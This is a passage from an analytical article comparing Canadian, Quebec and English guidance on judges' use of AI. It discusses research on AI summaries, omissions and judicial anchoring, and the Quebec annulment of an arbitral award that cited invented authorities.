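The Council and Quebec's guidelines both allow a tool to help with chronologies, but under different conditions. In a dispute over a kitchen renovation, for example, the homeowner and the contractor might agree on when they signed the contract and when work stopped, but not on when the homeowner first complained. The Council would let a tool pick the two agreed dates out of the parties' filings. Quebec's guidelines require the judge to identify the events first, so the tool only puts them in order. But a Quebec judge who has identified the complaint as an event could include both versions of its date, while the Council's permitted category covers only uncontested facts.

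The gap on inconsistencies is narrower than the table suggests, because only the optional annex mentions consistency. A judge who asked a tool only to place conflicting statements side by side might comply with the main text while departing from the annex. Asking the tool which witness had been less consistent would go against both the annex and the main text, and would come close to the Council's own prohibition on assessing credibility.

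The Council permits judges to use AI to improve the form of their own texts but puts the translation of preliminary reasons in the high-risk category. If "texts" includes draft judgments, a judge could use AI more freely to reword a paragraph of reasons than to translate it. That would be odd, since both rewording and translation can change the paragraph's meaning. A cautious judge would apply the high-risk condition to both.

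The last row affects all the others because a judge usually has to give the tool a document to summarize testimony, compare statements or translate reasons. The Council prohibits this for court documents unless the court controls the tool, and in mid-September none of Quebec's four courts had deployed such a tool. The Council's more generous rule therefore doesn't help in practice if a Superior Court judge wants to translate a draft, since the draft is almost certainly a court document.

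It is less clear whether the phrase "documents judiciaires" in Vernier's article also covers what the parties file. If it means only documents that the court produces, a judge could still remove the names from a filed contract and give it to a commercial chatbot under Quebec's conditions. If it means anything in the court file, the Council rules this out. On this broader reading, the Council's text leaves a Quebec judge with fewer uses today than the chief judges' text does, even though it looks more permissive.

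### A judge who has to follow both

Vernier writes that the Council's guidelines are in addition to Quebec's. That suggests a judge should consult both, but not which one to follow if they conflict. The chief judges signed Quebec's guidelines before the Council's new edition existed and included no rule for conflicts with it. The reports on the new edition don't mention such a rule either. Quebec's guidelines are recommendations, and the Council described its first edition as advisory, so neither document obviously overrides the other.

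A judge can comply with both texts by following the stricter one on each task, because neither requires judges to use AI. The Superior Court judge in the dispute over the will would therefore hire a human translator for the draft, compare the notary's statements personally and keep the court file out of commercial chatbots.

However, this judge may do less than either text alone would allow. The loss is small for now, because the Superior Court has not deployed a tool and much of what the Council permits depends on one. If the court deployed one, the loss would grow. The Council would then let the judge use it to translate the draft and search the transcript for conflicts, but the chief judges would still advise against the translation and, in Annex A, against the search.

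A judge might then reasonably prefer the Council's advice on inconsistencies, because the only direct obstacle is in an optional annex. Following the Council on translation would be harder to justify, because the exclusion of draft judgments is in the main text and protects the secrecy of deliberations, and the judge's own chief justice signed it. A judge who translated a draft could cite the Council's guidelines in response to a complaint, but would still be departing from the court's advice.

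Uploading a filed document to a commercial chatbot carries the opposite risk. The judge might meet every condition in the Quebec text and still have to explain the upload to the Council, whose guidelines may prohibit it. Departing from those guidelines isn't automatically misconduct, but few judges would want to risk such a finding to save reading time.

The chief judges could remove most of this uncertainty. They have promised to review their text in light of best judicial practice in Canada, among other things, and the Council's new edition is an obvious source to consider. The Council's members include the chief justices of Canada's superior and appeal courts, so Marie-Anne Paquette and Geneviève Cotnam, who signed the Quebec text for the Superior Court and the Court of Appeal, also sit on the Council.

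The other two signatories lead courts that the Council doesn't oversee, so the second edition partly undoes the uniformity that the joint text created. A Superior Court judge can now cite national guidance that allows a search for inconsistencies, but that guidance doesn't cover a Court of Québec judge hearing a fraud trial in the same courthouse.

### Does the list give judges positive guidance?

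Tom Macintosh Zheng, whose organization Courtready tracks invented citations, told Mach that the new edition explains "in a very useful way" which tasks suit AI. He said lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him about this. He also thinks the Council's change of aim matters because AI could make courts more efficient, and he sees no reason to limit the benefits to Canada's big corporate law firms.

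The format addresses much of Shniger's complaint that Quebec's judges learn only what not to do. A judge can look up a task, find its category and see whether extra verification is necessary. Quebec's guidelines also name acceptable tasks, but the conditions for those tasks are spread over several sections. The Council's middle category is especially useful for borderline tasks, because the judge gets an answer other than "abstain".

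Judges need to know more than which category a use falls into. "Independent verification" could mean checking what the tool found or repeating the whole search, and whether the tool is worth using depends on which is meant. Judges also need to know how to word a request so that a permitted summary does not become a prohibited assessment of credibility. Worked examples would help with both, as they would in Quebec.

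The Council also gives courts more guidance than Quebec's chief judges do. According to Vernier, the Council's second edition covers how courts should evaluate a tool before deploying it and monitor it afterwards, as well as prompt injection and future autonomous AI agents. On the same day, the Council published separate guidance on digital evidence that may have been made or altered with AI. It includes checklists for judges, who may need to decide whether a recording is genuine.

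### The rest of Canada

Before the second edition came out, the Council's influence rested on its more abstract 2024 text. Eleven courts reported that the text's principles shaped how their judges approach generative AI, according to Canadian Lawyer's 2026 survey, *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. Other courts had no AI policy yet but were considering one. For courts that did not take part, the magazine relied on public notices. The survey responses are courts' accounts of their own policies, so they provide little evidence of what individual judges do.

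Some courts also have rules for law clerks, whom Quebec's joint guidelines do not mention. Canadian Lawyer found that at one court in the survey, the justices follow the Council's guidelines, but clerks may use generative AI to support judicial work only in limited circumstances. For example, they can use the AI-generated case summaries on CanLII to navigate a decision, but cannot cite them directly. Without such a rule, a judge who avoids chatbots may still receive a research memo that a clerk wrote with one.

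Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 167 of them, about two-thirds, had no AI policy in July. The figure includes many small tribunals and covers AI policies of any kind, not only rules for judges. But it means Quebec's chief judges were ahead of most of the country in publishing anything.

According to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*, Canadian courts were using AI mainly for translation, transcription pilots and research support as of June 2026, with no system-wide mandatory training. Translation is among the most established uses, but the Council treats translating preliminary reasons for judgment as high-risk, and Quebec's chief judges rule out AI translation of drafts. The conflict with current practice is limited, because much court translation involves decisions that judges have already finished.

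The Federal Court, which hears matters such as immigration and intellectual property cases, took a different approach from both. On 20 December 2023 it issued what Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* identifies as interim principles and guidelines on the court's own use of AI. It promised not to use AI in decision-making without first consulting the public. For its internal administrative uses, according to Torys' *Is AI judging me?*, it committed itself to seven principles:

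- accountability;
- respect for fundamental rights;
- non-discrimination;
- accuracy;
- transparency;
- cybersecurity;
- keeping a human in the loop.

These are promises by an institution, so they give an individual judge little help with a particular summary or chronology. They do give the public a say before the court changes its position, which Quebec's guidelines do not. But a promise to consult is weaker than a prohibition, because the court could consult and then go ahead. The Council's guidelines, which also cover Federal Court judges because they are federally appointed, already rule out letting AI decide questions of law or fact, whatever a consultation might find.

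### England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have guidance for their individual use of AI. Since 9 October 2026, they have also had a separate statement on how the judiciary adopts it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the approach as "cautious but positive". It is for senior judges working with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on matters such as training, pilots and governance.

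As in Canada, the core prohibition is that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The practical difference is in how tools are controlled. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that judges may use only approved tools for judicial purposes, and that these must have web access disabled, provide enterprise data protection and keep data in the UK. A steering group under the lead judge for AI reviews legal, ethical and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead.

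If the UK data residency requirement covers storage but not processing, it could leave the same gap that Quebec's Superior Court found during its trial.

The English judiciary has piloted AI for several of the tasks that the two Canadian texts treat differently, including summaries, chronologies and document analysis. Scottish Legal News reports that the pilots examined how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. A court would need this evidence to sort tasks by risk with some confidence.

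England's guidance for individual judges dates from December 2023. EIN, a British immigration law service, reproduces the latest version, dated 31 October 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, judges may find AI helpful for summarizing large bodies of text and for administrative tasks, but the guidance warns against using it for legal research or analysis. England is more cautious about legal research than the Council, which classes identifying sentencing ranges, a form of such research, as high-risk.

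England is more permissive about finished judgments. In April 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, described how judges use AI to prepare anonymized versions, especially in family cases. According to the New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), the judge first writes the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests changes, which the judge can accept or reject.

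A Quebec judge who followed the joint guidelines could not use AI to suggest which names to remove from a judgment, even though the purpose is to protect the people in the case. The software would have to read the names, and section 5.3 excludes identifiable data from every acceptable use. If the judgment has not been released, the exclusion of drafts also applies.

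## Whether AI can summarize evidence without judging it

The guidelines let software help with descriptive selection but reserve normative selection for the judge. The two are hard to separate when a summary is shorter than its source, because the software has to choose what to leave out.

Suppose a tenant in Montreal breaks her wrist on the outside stairs of her building one January morning and sues the landlord. A neighbour testifies:

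> "I left for work around seven. It was still dark. The stairs were icy. The landlord's son was putting down salt, maybe ten minutes before she fell. I couldn't tell you how much. She had a bag in each hand. She wasn't holding the railing. That railing has been loose since the summer. I told the landlord about it in November."

Here are two accurate summaries:

- The neighbour said that the landlord's son was salting the stairs, maybe ten minutes before the fall, and that the tenant had a bag in each hand and was not holding the railing.
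- The neighbour said that the stairs were icy, that the railing had been loose since the summer, and that he told the landlord about it in November.

Both summaries name the neighbour as the speaker and keep his statements in order, and a judge could confirm every word from the recording. But the first helps the landlord and the second helps the tenant. There are 84 ways to choose three of the neighbour's nine statements, and all 84 summaries would pass a line-by-line check.

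Even a balanced summary requires the software to judge the evidence. To include something for each side, it has to sort the statements by whom they help, which depends on the law. In a case about a loose railing, for example, a warning in November matters because a landlord who knew about the railing and didn't fix it is more clearly at fault. If the summary includes the warning but omits that it was dark, the software has treated the warning as more relevant, even if no one asked it to rank the evidence.

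Section 4.3 of the Cour supérieure du Québec's guidelines rules out any use of AI that has the effect of interpreting the relevance of facts. Read strictly, the section would exclude almost every summary, including those that section 5.2 allows.

### Letting the judge fix the rule

The best defence of the distinction between summarizing and judging is that the judge can choose the selection rule before the software processes the testimony. The judge might ask for every statement that mentions a time or date, with the speaker's name, in the original order. For the neighbour's testimony, the list would contain his departure around seven, the salting maybe ten minutes before the fall, the railing that had been loose since the summer, and the warning in November.

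That list also leaves things out, such as the two bags. But the judge wrote the rule, so the judge knows what kind of thing is missing. Two people with opposite views of the case would also produce nearly the same list. Choosing the rule is still a normative selection, but the judge has made it, as the guidelines require.

| Request | Who decides what stays in? | How the judge can find a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
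| Every date, with the speaker, in order | The judge | Look through the source for dates |
| Every mention of the railing | The judge | Search for "railing" and similar words |
| One sentence for each answer a witness gave | The judge, who keeps all of them | Count the answers |
| Three days of testimony in two pages | Mostly the software | Read all the testimony |
| The key points | The software | Read all the testimony |
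| Any contradictions | Partly the software | Read all the testimony and compare |

The defence holds for the first three requests, a clause-by-clause restatement of a contract, and most chronologies. It fails for an ordinary request to "summarize this", because the software must drop statements to meet a page limit and hasn't been told which ones. Most people who ask a chatbot for a summary probably want this kind.

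A fixed rule also leaves some discretion in borderline cases. The software has to decide whether "still dark" counts as a time. It can also keep every answer but lose a qualification, as when it turns "maybe ten minutes" into "ten minutes". The neighbour's uncertainty might matter if the son gives a different time.

### How summaries change what they keep

Dropping qualifications is a well-documented fault of AI summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category, changed a past-tense finding to the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

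DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the studies they summarized in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did much better, and their conclusions did not differ significantly in breadth from those in the original abstracts. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

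Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate of broad conclusions fell from 11% to 4%. A judge therefore can't assume that adding "be strictly accurate" to a request helps.

The study's percentages are a poor guide to courtroom use in late 2026. The newest models it tested date from March 2025, and companies have replaced them several times since. Scientific writing also lends itself to generalization more than testimony does, and 54% of the original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. But the same type of error can occur in summaries of testimony. If "she wasn't holding the railing" became "she does not hold the railing", the summary would describe what the tenant did one morning as a habit, making her look more careless than the evidence shows.

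### How the request changes what they leave out

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer studied something closer to the problem of the two summaries in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025). They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize each of 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court four times, once with no assigned role and three times as a judge or a lawyer in the case, such as a prosecutor or defence attorney. Other models then listed the facts in each judgment and checked which of them appeared in each of the 1,600 summaries.

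Summaries written for lawyers on opposing sides included fewer of the facts than summaries written for a judge or for no particular reader. Three people with Swiss legal training rated a sample of the summaries and saw the same pattern, though the sample covered only ten cases.

The slant in the choice of facts was small. In criminal cases, the defence attorney's summaries included facts that helped the defence only one to four percentage points more often than facts that hurt it. Summaries with no assigned role favoured the defence by almost five points. For the lawyers' versions, the researchers had also explicitly asked for arguments that supported the client, so they had requested some slant.

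The result for the neutral request is more useful to judges than the result for the defence attorney, because a judge who names no side can still get a summary that leans slightly, with no sign of it in the text. The Swiss test may also understate the difficulty of summarizing raw testimony. It used judgments, which contain only facts that the parties agreed on or that one of them proved, so a court had already done much of the selection.

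Cho and colleagues also worry that a model could infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust its summaries to match. They did not test this. If it happens, a judge who had already asked a chatbot several questions about careless tenants might get a summary closer to the first one of the neighbour's testimony.

### Missing facts are hard to catch

Medicine offers a closer parallel to testimony, because many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts a note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. It then tests whether a second AI model can find the omissions by comparing the note with the transcript.

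The test used 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single planted error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A working checker should score the flawed note lower than the clean one, and random guessing would do this half the time. Across eight designs, the AI checkers did so for 79 to 94% of the added or altered facts, but for only 50 to 63% of the missing ones.

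Rewording the request did not fix this, but changing the task helped somewhat. When the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, the better of two versions flagged only 37% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

This supports fixing a rule in advance, because a checker can give a definite answer to "Does the summary mention the railing?" but wouldn't know what to look for if asked "Is anything missing?" It also supports the guidelines' rule that judges must check against the source, since a second chatbot is unlikely to notice what a summary omits.

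People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But people also leave things out when they write. When the team compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one significant discrepancy, most often a missing fact. The standard was strict, since a good medical note can leave out much of what a patient says. A judge's handwritten notes of a long hearing would probably not be much more complete, so a fair test of AI summaries has to compare them with human summaries, not with a perfect record.

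### Finding contradictions

Dmitry Shniger, the lawyer who criticized the guidelines' form, thinks AI is best at pointing out inconsistencies. He has a point in simple cases. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test with 380 sets of statements about the positions of objects on an imaginary map. In each set, the statements could not all be true. GPT-4o detected the conflict in 15% of the sets, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, detected it in 99%.

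Testimony is messier because when two witnesses disagree about a time, one may be lying or guessing, or they may mean different moments. In *LegalWiz* (2025), Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues say that earlier tests rarely went beyond pairs of single sentences, and they built synthetic legal documents with six kinds of planted contradiction. A month later, *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) reported significant gaps in models' ability to find and explain subtle inconsistencies in contracts. Newer models may have narrowed those gaps.

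*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test for environmental law enforcement, shows why it is hard to summarize evidence without judging it. A model receives several items of evidence and has to report conflicts over dates, values, places or people, losing marks for both false alarms and missed conflicts. It also has to identify which items validly support the alleged violation, a task that falls to the judge in a Quebec courtroom.

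### Guessing from memory and reading a document

Invented court decisions mostly come from a different kind of request, in which the user supplies no document and the model answers from its training data. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, tests how models handle such requests with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining to answer, out of those it failed to answer correctly.

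The rates for leading models range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of those questions and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

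A rate of 59% is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Of the other 42 in every hundred, it answered 11%, or about five, wrongly and declined to answer about 37.

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, so a judge who learned in September how far to trust a chatbot might have been wrong by the end of November.

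A model handles a supplied document differently from a fact it learned in training. Training leaves it with billions of numerical settings and no stored copy of most texts. Facts that appeared thousands of times in the training data strongly affect those settings, but one that appeared once may have almost no effect, so a model asked about it can easily produce something that merely sounds right. If the judge pastes in the neighbour's testimony, the words are part of the input, and the model can draw on them at every step of its answer. It can copy "November" from the page rather than reconstruct it.

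This is a good reason for the chief judges to prefer that AI work from a closed source rather than answer an open question. It also means the 59% figure is not an estimate of how often an AI summary of testimony will be wrong.

Models still make mistakes about documents they are given. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning across 4,592 pages of PDF files, which was in line with the highest scores so far. The score fell to 28.0% at the model's highest effort setting. The test is deliberately hard, and listing the dates in a witness's testimony is much easier. But a judge who uploads a thick file of scanned exhibits and asks a complicated question is giving the model a task closer to the test.

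### Anchoring in sitting judges

An accurate summary could still influence the judge who reads it. The chief judges warn about cognitive anchoring, and there is unusually direct evidence that judges are susceptible to it.

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested whether common errors of judgment affect judges. The participants were 167 American federal magistrate judges, according to the passage that Above the Law quotes. In the anchoring experiment, all the judges set damages for a serious injury, but some first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit.

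The motion was frivolous because the injury was plainly worth more, so the judges could learn nothing from it about the right amount. Yet those who ruled on it awarded 29% less than those who did not, as Rachlinski recounts in *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring* in The Volokh Conspiracy.

Later experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, including Canada, found the same weakness (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015, *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*). Judges who learned of a legal cap on damages gave larger awards than those who did not, and judges who set sentences in months chose shorter ones than those who set them in years.

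In one version, judges had to fine a noisy bar named for its street number. The median fine was $1,000 for "Roadhouse 58" and $1,683 for "Roadhouse 11,866", and seven judges fined the second bar exactly $11,866. *Anchoring’s Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) reports 563 judges, while Rachlinski's blog post reports 526. In the post's figures, the difference in fines between the two groups only just reached statistical significance, so the seven judges who copied the street number are perhaps stronger evidence that it influenced the fines.

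A street address influenced the judges in these experiments, even though they had every reason to ignore it. A number from a chatbot would therefore very likely pull a judge's own number toward it, even if the judge had decided that the software was unreliable.

The experiments show much less about AI summaries, because they concerned numbers in hypothetical cases and none used AI text. They leave open whether a summary that mentions the salt and omits the railing would bias a judge toward the landlord in the same way, whether judges would discount it because software wrote it, and whether reading the full testimony afterwards would undo the effect. In real cases, judges also hear both sides argue, which might correct the effect of a one-sided summary.

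Annex A's advice to form an analysis before consulting a tool fits the research reasonably well. Rachlinski writes that the only certain cure for anchoring is never to learn of the anchor, and that offering a competing number does not work. A judge who writes down a figure before consulting the software at least has a record of it from before the software could influence it.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

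Whether checking cancels the gain in efficiency, as the chief judges warn it sometimes can, depends on what the judge checks for.

In a hypothetical case, a judge needs ten hours to read a 600-page transcript, and an AI summary of it contains 50 statements, each with a page number. If checking a statement takes two minutes, the judge can check all 50 in an hour and forty minutes. This saves more than eight hours and catches every false statement, but it doesn't catch omissions unless the judge happens to notice one on a neighbouring page. To find out what the summary left out, the judge has to read all 600 pages, which brings the total to eleven hours and forty minutes. With any other realistic figures, the saving would still come from the pages the judge does not read.

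The guidelines don't make clear whether judges must check a summary for omissions as well as errors. Section 5.3 requires independent verification of "tout contenu généré" (all generated content), and an omitted fact is not generated content. A judge who confirmed all 50 statements in a summary but never learned about the loose railing it omitted would have complied with the literal wording. If the chief judges meant to require a search for omissions too, their remark about efficiency is too mild, because a summary could then rarely save reading time.

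AI could still save judges other kinds of work. A trial judge has already heard the testimony and may notice from memory, at least in the first few days, that a summary leaves out a fact. The summary saves that judge from typing the factual background but doesn't replace the hearing. An appeal judge, who wasn't in the courtroom, has no such memory. Checking also takes little time when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the page where a published decision discusses loose railings.

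The Superior Court's trial of its own assistants does not settle the matter, because it asked judges whether they had saved time and did not time them. An experiment could. The organizers would take transcripts from finished cases, remove the names, and have lawyers for each side list in advance the facts that matter. Each judge would then work through several transcripts in one of three ways, in random order:

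- reading the transcript with no AI summary;
- reading an AI summary and confirming each statement in it;
- reading an AI summary and then the whole transcript.

Some summaries would contain a planted false statement, and others would lack an important fact. The organizers would time every step, including the removal of names, and count how many of the planted errors each judge caught. If judges using the third method took as long as those using the first and caught no more errors, the chief judges' warning would be correct for summaries. If judges using the second method were much faster but missed most of the omissions, the results would show how much accuracy is lost for the time saved. Recruitment need not be an obstacle, since Rachlinski and his colleagues persuaded hundreds of judges to decide imaginary cases.

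The same experiment could test whether prose summaries anchor judges. Half the judges would first read the summary that mentions the salt and the two bags, and the other half would read the one that mentions the loose railing and the warning in November. All of them would then read the neighbour's full testimony and divide the blame between landlord and tenant. If the two groups still divided it differently, reading the full testimony would not be enough to undo the effect of the software's selection.

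## How a litigant could learn that a judge used AI, and what could follow

### The disputed fraud judgment

In March 2026, La Presse reported that a Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case appeared to cite decisions that do not exist. *Where's the source for this?*, in National Magazine, reports that the defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment contains fake Supreme Court of Canada case law. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so no court is known to have found that the citations are false or that they affected the outcome.

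No one has established that AI was involved either, as National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) points out, although Lee assumes it was. An invented Supreme Court decision is a reason to suspect AI, but someone other than the judge may have used it. A law clerk could have taken the citation from a chatbot, or the judge could have copied it from the plaintiffs' brief. The citation could also be a garbled reference to a real case.

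The parties can test the last two explanations by searching the plaintiffs' filings for the same citation and CanLII for a real decision with a similar name or number. To find out whether the judge or a clerk used a chatbot, someone would have to ask them how they prepared the judgment, and the secrecy of deliberations normally prevents that.

### An arbitrator's invented authorities

The Superior Court has already ruled on a similar problem in an arbitrator's decision. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) calls the judgment the first Canadian decision about the use of AI by a decision-maker instead of by the parties.

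The Centre de Santé Osman, which provides housing and care for adults, claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority for places it had declared available before its first resident arrived. Its contract gave it 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement. The authority confirmed its refusal to pay in November 2021, but the notice did not arrive until August 2024. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

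To show that a contract can impose such a deadline, the arbitrator cited five sources:

- an article from 2016 attributed to the legal author Frédéric Bachand;
- two decisions of Quebec's Court of Appeal;
- one decision of the Superior Court;
- an arbitral award concerning the CHU Sainte-Justine hospital.

None of them exists. The reference numbers for the three court decisions lead to other cases on unrelated subjects, and nobody could find the article. SOQUIJ, a Quebec legal publisher, confirmed that the hospital award did not exist. A real labour tribunal decision has a similar reference number, but it concerns a 30-day limit in Quebec's Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited the award as an example of a 30-day limit in a contract. (This decision is probably why Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* lists six faulty authorities.)

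The health authority, by then part of Santé Québec, argued that the court should not conclude, without an expert witness, that the sources were fake or that AI had produced them. Sheehan disagreed. In a civil case, a party only has to prove that something is more likely true than not, and anyone can look up a reference number and see that it belongs to a different case.

Sheehan inferred from the fake sources that the arbitrator had used AI, because every source the arbitrator relied on in his own analysis was false. The award's other case citations appeared only in its summaries of the parties' arguments. The judgment contains no admission or explanation from the arbitrator, but AI seems the most likely origin of five well-formed references to sources that don't exist.

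Sheehan also concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority. This is less certain, because an arbitrator could decide alone that the notice was late and then ask a chatbot for cases to support that conclusion. Sheehan's other finding, that the arbitrator had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome" (in Daily Jus's translation), is true whether he consulted the software before or after making up his mind.

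### Why the court treated it as delegation

As with the award against Laprade, the court could intervene only on a few grounds, and neither legal error nor the use of AI is among them.

Osman and its association first argued that the 90-day deadline violated a rule against changing limitation periods by contract. Sheehan rejected this argument, partly because the Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable notice requirement in a construction case in 2012. The arbitrator could therefore have cited a real decision to support much the same conclusion.

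The remaining ground was that the arbitrator had not respected the agreed procedure. The parties had agreed that a particular person would decide their dispute, so they were entitled to that person's decision. Sheehan supported this with the Court of Appeal's observation that decision-makers often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator who lets software write the reasons misses that chance to catch a mistake. This also helps explain why Quebec's chief judges want judges to write their own analysis, even if they have settled on a result.

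Sheehan then relied on the secrecy of deliberations. In an earlier arbitration case, the Court of Appeal held that arbitrators must not discuss a matter with outsiders once they begin deliberating, so that the award reflects their opinion "alone". Sheehan warned that a decision-maker who gives confidential information to an AI tool may breach the same duty.

A procedural breach justifies annulment only if it is serious. The court must weigh the nature of the breach and its effects on the integrity of the process and on the award. Sheehan found that the breach had probably had an important impact on the result, because a party could reasonably think that checking the sources would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, since a proper search might equally have turned up the 2012 decision. But the judgment also mentions another arbitrator who reached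 a different result on the same question, so the outcome was not certain.

Osman did not win the 1.2 million dollars it sought. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who would start the case again. He also awarded legal costs, which the losing side normally pays, so Santé Québec presumably had to pay them even though it had not written the award.

Sheehan wrote that there is nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and that the rule against delegation does not stop decision-makers from using researchers, clerks or help with translation and citations, as long as they remain responsible for writing the reasons. An award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* sums up the principle as permitting assistance but prohibiting delegation, and extends it to judicial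 decisions. Sheehan cited the Canadian Judicial Council's rule for judges, but he was deciding only what happens to an arbitrator's award.

### Why a judgment might survive the same mistake

People who go to arbitration choose their decision-maker and agree to accept the result, including most mistakes. Courts therefore check whether the arbitration followed the agreed process, not whether the decision was correct. Litigants in court don't choose their judge, and they can usually appeal to have the judge's errors corrected.

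| | Arbitral award | Superior Court judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to challenge it | Application to annul, within three months | Appeal to the Court of Appeal |
| An error of law | Not a ground | A ground |
| An error of fact | Not a ground | A ground if it is obvious and affected the result |
| An invented authority | Counts if it reveals a serious breach of the agreed procedure | Counts if the law is wrong, the reasons are inadequate or the judge did not really decide |
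| If the challenge succeeds | The award falls and the parties may have to start again | The appeal court can correct the decision or order a new trial |

Oddly, an award can therefore be set aside because of an invented case even if its conclusion is legally sound, as may have happened to the award by Osman's arbitrator. A judgment with the same defect might be upheld on appeal, because the appeal judges can find the correct law themselves and reach the same conclusion. Sheehan acknowledged that a decision without a reviewable error might survive an appeal despite a procedural failing, but left the question open.

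The defendants in the fraud case therefore cannot rely on the arbitration ruling alone to get the same outcome. They can make more arguments than Osman could, but they must also address the possibility that the judge was right about the law.

### Applying *Cojocaru* to AI-written reasons

*Cojocaru*, the 2013 case in which a judge copied the plaintiffs' submissions, is the closest Supreme Court precedent on reasons that someone else wrote. Under its test, a court presumes that the judge decided the case independently unless the appellant shows otherwise.

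An appellant would find it harder to prove that a judge copied from a chatbot than from a party's submissions. In *Cojocaru*, anyone could compare the judgment with the plaintiffs' submissions. A chatbot's answer usually exists only in the user's account, which the losing party can't access.

If the copying were discovered, however, it would look worse than copying from a brief. The hospital's side in *Cojocaru* had seen the plaintiffs' arguments and had a chance to answer them. Neither side would have seen what a chatbot wrote for the judge, so the judge could have decided the case on an argument that the parties had no chance to answer. An appellant could argue that this denied them the right to be heard, in addition to relying on *Cojocaru*.

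An invented citation is also stronger evidence of inattention than copied prose, because a judge may have read and agreed with a paragraph copied from a brief but cannot have read a decision that does not exist. The strength of this evidence depends on what the citation was for.

In a 90-page fraud judgment, for instance, the judge might analyse the bank records and testimony in detail but cite one invented case for the rule that a plaintiff must prove fraud on the balance of probabilities. That rule is Canadian law, and real decisions support it. An appeal court would probably criticize the citation but uphold the result, because the rest of the judgment shows that the judge considered the evidence.

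The invented case might instead support a disputed legal claim, such as that a director is personally liable for a fraud the director knew nothing about. The appeal judges would then decide whether that claim is correct. If it is not, the defendants can win on an ordinary error of law without proving anything about AI or the judge's state of mind.

*Cojocaru* would matter most for a judgment that, like the arbitrator's award, cited almost entirely false authorities and barely discussed the evidence. Sheehan was willing to infer delegation from the false citations alone. But he did not mention *Cojocaru*, and an appellant challenging a judge would also have to overcome the presumption of integrity.

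Lee is more pessimistic about a judgment's chances on appeal. She argues that if a judge cites an invented authority, either the stated principle is not the law, or it is the law but the judge never checked its source. Even in the second case, she thinks the judgment is unlikely to survive, because of doubts about whether the judge reasoned independently. She adds that reasons must let the parties understand why they won or lost and let an appeal court review the decision, and that inadequate reasons can lead to a new trial. But appeal courts, as she notes, read reasons generously, and a single invented citation seldom makes a judgment impossible to follow. Her prediction therefore fits a judgment that rests on invented cases much better than one that cites a single invented case.

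### The disagreement over disclosure

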